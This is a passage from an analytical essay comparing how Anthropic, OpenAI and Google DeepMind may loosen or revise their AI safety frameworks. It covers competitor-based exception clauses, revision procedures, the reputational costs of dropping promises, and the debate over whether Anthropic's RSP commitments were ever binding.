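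The reversal matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose Anthropic hears that a rival may have a highly capable model, but cannot find out whether this is true or how well the rival protects the model. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would have had little basis for an exception, so its safeguards would have stayed in place. Under version 3.0, neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is this uncertain. Anthropic wrote that in many cases it would not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applied and would have to use its best judgment.

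Under version 3.0, Anthropic will also make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could match it at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

Anthropic must disclose more under version 3.0 than under version 2.0. Its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of other companies if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to those companies' models. The report must then also explain how the comparison affected the decision, and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. But Anthropic decides whether the risk is high enough for these duties to apply.

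Version 2 of OpenAI's framework sets the strictest trigger for lowering requirements. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements in the same area of risk, but only if it judges that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

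The requirement to stay ahead of the other developer may set only a low minimum. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI requires 8 while a careless rival scores 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. Other careful companies with the same clause could do the same, until all of them were just above the most careless developer. The condition about overall risk might stop them sooner, but each company would assess that for itself. thezvi raised a similar objection to Anthropic's version 3.0, writing that it was no comfort for a company to be as responsible as its least responsible major rival.

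OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. It tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when assessing whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This means considering other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The group could conclude that a weaker safeguard is enough because a similar model is already available elsewhere. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, but it does not have to announce that it has lowered a requirement.

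Google DeepMind had the loosest wording. It wrote in version 2.0, in a sentence it later removed, that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It could therefore decline to adopt them without showing that a rival had done anything dangerous. It argued that its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. It could also adjust those levels, whatever its competitors did, if it decided that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweighed the risks. It did not promise to announce either decision, though it aimed to share information with governments if a model that had reached a threshold posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

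| Framework | What frees the company | Who judges | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | An extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state | Not stated, though Anthropic must consult governments | Its case for loosening, as far as possible |
| Anthropic 2.0 | A developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | The overall level of risk, including from its own models |
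| Anthropic 3.0 | Too little evidence that Anthropic is well ahead or that its competitors are careful | Anthropic | A comparison with competitors, if it finds the industry-wide risk high and relies on the comparison |
| OpenAI 2 | A developer has a high or critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the other developer's |
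| Google DeepMind 2.0 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Not stated | Nothing specific |

None of these clauses limits a company's general power to revise its framework, so a company can avoid the strict conditions on an exception by changing the rule itself, and the conditions give little protection. Anthropic replaced version 2.0 without claiming that a rival had met the conditions in the old footnote, so the footnote's duties to acknowledge the risk and lobby for regulation never applied.

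### The argument that the frameworks do not bind

Critics can argue that a commitment binds a company only if the company cannot release itself at will. Each of the three companies can revise its framework, so by this argument the frameworks do not bind them.

The argument as worded has a gap, because an author who can revise a rule may not be able to revise it at will. A parliament can repeal a tax, but its members still owe it until the repeal takes effect. Anthropic's late evaluations were likewise a breach, even though the company could have lengthened the interval between evaluations beforehand.

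So the frameworks do bind the companies between revisions. Critics can reply that this matters little if a company can always revise a rule before it becomes inconvenient. Whether they are right depends on what a company loses by revising a rule and how much the procedure restricts revisions.

### What it costs to drop a promise

People often keep promises they could break, because they would lose a lot by breaking them. Suppose waiting for a safeguard would cost a company $50 million in lost sales, while openly dropping the safeguard would cost it $80 million as customers and staff lose trust and leave. The company is free to drop the safeguard, but it has good reason to keep it. If competition then raises the cost of waiting to $200 million, the company will probably drop it.

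In February 2024, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company likewise told the journalist who wrote the Obsolete article that voluntary governance works for a time, but that competitive pressure takes over once companies get close to human-level AI. If the researcher is right, concern for reputation will keep the rules in place while models are fairly safe, but not when models are most dangerous.

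The expected cost of dropping the safeguard also depends on whether outsiders notice. If they have only a 50 per cent chance of spotting the change, that cost falls from $80 million to $40 million, which is less than the original cost of waiting. A vague changelog therefore makes a promise weaker as well as harder to follow.

Anthropic did rewrite its policy, but the process was slow and the change drew heavy criticism. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, started pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect. He rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time and said he would have liked somewhat less friction. According to thezvi, almost all mainstream coverage presented the change as Anthropic abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. Small revisions seem much easier, since Anthropic made four more within five months.

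Karnofsky also gave some evidence that a revisable promise can change what a company does. Anthropic made its models harder to jailbreak on certain dangerous topics, and he believed it would not have reached that level of resistance without something very much like the RSP. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and all of them knew from the policy that the company's leadership wanted it done. He thought this shared understanding had more effect than the threat of a pause. He is not a neutral judge, because he helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, but he also admitted that he was unsure whether this goal had been worth the effort.

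Karnofsky had another objection to stricter promises. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, so the company was under pressure to find that the model had not crossed it. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to make the frameworks impossible to revise, because a company that cannot loosen a rule may instead interpret its test results more generously, which outsiders would find much harder to detect than a change in the text.

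### What a procedure can restrict

Obsolete asked what a commitment meant if Anthropic could walk it back without public scrutiny. A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "a defined process" for updates and was rigorous about them. This is a fair answer to the concern that an executive could abruptly remove a safeguard.

But Anthropic's process for revising the policy does not restrict what a revision may contain. None of the three companies has said that it will never weaken a particular safeguard, so a board that follows every step can approve any change. The board can also revise the steps themselves, because they are part of the same text.

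Even so, a promise to give notice offers some protection against its own removal. Anthropic would have to publish a version of the RSP without the notice clause before it could change the policy secretly without breaking its word, so outsiders would get at least one warning. OpenAI has not promised notice of ordinary revisions, so it would not have to give that warning. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 that it would publish substantive revisions "as appropriate", which let the company decide which changes were substantive and when publication was appropriate.

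A law such as California's SB 53 can impose a limit that a developer cannot remove. Developers covered by SB 53 can still weaken their safeguards, but they cannot keep a material change secret.

### What Anthropic led people to expect

Karnofsky mainly defended version 3.0 by arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The text largely supports him, although the only major loosening that version 1.0 described was for an emergency. Karnofsky accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and accepted that the company was responsible for that impression.

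Some of its employees had encouraged that impression. thezvi quotes an old exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not follow the Sirens. He also said that people who pointed out that Anthropic could revise the policy were often dismissed and insulted.

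Outsiders cannot check Habryka's private conversations, and Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. But Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, largely conceded the point. He wrote that much of the text of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He said this showed poor judgment, including his own.

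This matters because people may have acted on what they heard. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that the RSP had played some role in recruitment but disputed the claim about regulation, saying that Anthropic had meant to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them.

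Suppose someone took a job at Anthropic because a colleague told them the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic is entitled to change the policy through its update process, but that person can't get back the years they spent there. They could have read the clause about updates, so they share some responsibility. But Anthropic's share is larger if its staff told people not to worry about that clause.

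Some critics would rather Anthropic stopped using the word "commitment". When Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations, one LessWrong commenter wrote that treating commitments as things the company could change when it saw fit "seems to cheapen the term". The commenter did not object to a provisional statement of intent, as long as nobody mistook it for a promise. After version 3.0, thezvi proposed that Anthropic say it was "intending" to do things. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy" instead.

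Thomas's phrase is more accurate because Anthropic has to publish a revision no later than the day it stops following a rule, whereas a company can change its intentions without telling anyone. But the phrase needs a version number to be useful, as in "Under version 3.4, we will share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees." Readers can then see what Anthropic has promised and that version 3.5 may be different.

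### Open and silent withdrawal

thezvi, whose real name is Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that breaking a commitment officially now showed more integrity than breaking it silently later. He thought Anthropic had already been making decisions largely according to whether its arguments seemed reasonable, so it was better to admit this. But he did not think that honesty cancelled the debt, and wrote that Anthropic should pay a price for breaking its promises even if it had good reasons.

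Habryka took a similar view. He called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. Accountability matters even when a company is right to break a promise, because if it can do so without penalty whenever it has a good argument, it risks nothing by making promises, and people can't learn anything from the next one.

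Karnofsky wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a policy is bad. He wrote that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that not every change should be hard. However, Anthropic has most of the evidence about the merits. An outsider who cannot see how well a safeguard works, or what it costs, has some reason to be suspicious when the company that pays for it decides to remove it.

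Thomas also said that Anthropic's staff could see early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, 13 months before the public saw the new policy. So the company was already discussing a replacement when its spokesperson defended its process to Obsolete in May 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that the old commitments depended on a favourable environment. Thomas answered that there had been no single moment of decision, and thezvi reported that the board had approved the changes only "very recently". Companies need to be able to discuss a change before they announce it, but during those months outsiders were relying on promises that some of the staff expected to disappear.

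Karnofsky thought that keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke its exception for rivals would have left employees with two incompatible plans. He also thought a last-minute change would have taught other companies to drop their commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Both he and thezvi preferred an early, explained change to a late one.

### A safeguard removed a week before it applies

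Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing any model above a certain threshold without a filter that blocks questions about weapons. The company plans to release such a model on 8 June, but the filter is not ready. On 1 June, the executives propose deleting the filter requirement. The board consults everyone it has to, approves the change and publishes the new text, which takes effect later that day. In the changelog, the company states plainly that it removed the requirement because waiting for the filter would have delayed the model. A week later, it releases the model without the filter.

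The company has not broken any of its rules. The procedure kept the filter requirement in force until 1 June, so the company could not have released the model in May without a breach. The public also knows what changed, why, and which directors approved it. Customers have a week to decide whether they still want the model, and legislators who think companies should not make such decisions alone have a clear example to cite.

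But the procedure has not protected the people whom the filter might have protected, nor has it preserved the main advantage of promising in advance. When the company wrote the rule, it did not know which model the rule would delay or how much the delay would cost, so it was under less pressure to reach a convenient answer about the danger. By 1 June it knew both, and it made the final decision under the pressure that an advance promise is supposed to avoid.

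Openness does not solve this problem. thezvi praised Anthropic for admitting the change early and contrasted this with "silently changing the RSP right before a release", which combines secrecy with bad timing. The company in this example is open about its change, but its timing is just as bad. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, eight days before it announced its first model with ASL-3 protections. That case is similar in some ways, although Anthropic kept the rest of the standard.

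The company could also have a good reason. Perhaps its engineers discovered in the last week of May that the filter stopped almost no attackers but blocked thousands of medical researchers. The board would follow the same steps and publish the same redline. Only the explanation in the changelog would differ, and outsiders might be unable to check it.

The company could protect the filter by promising that any loosening will apply only to models it has not yet started to train. The June model would then still need the filter even if the company dropped the requirement for later models. Such a promise would sometimes force a company to delay a model because of a rule it had good reason to drop. But nobody could loosen a rule to clear a model they were about to release. None of the three companies has made this promise.
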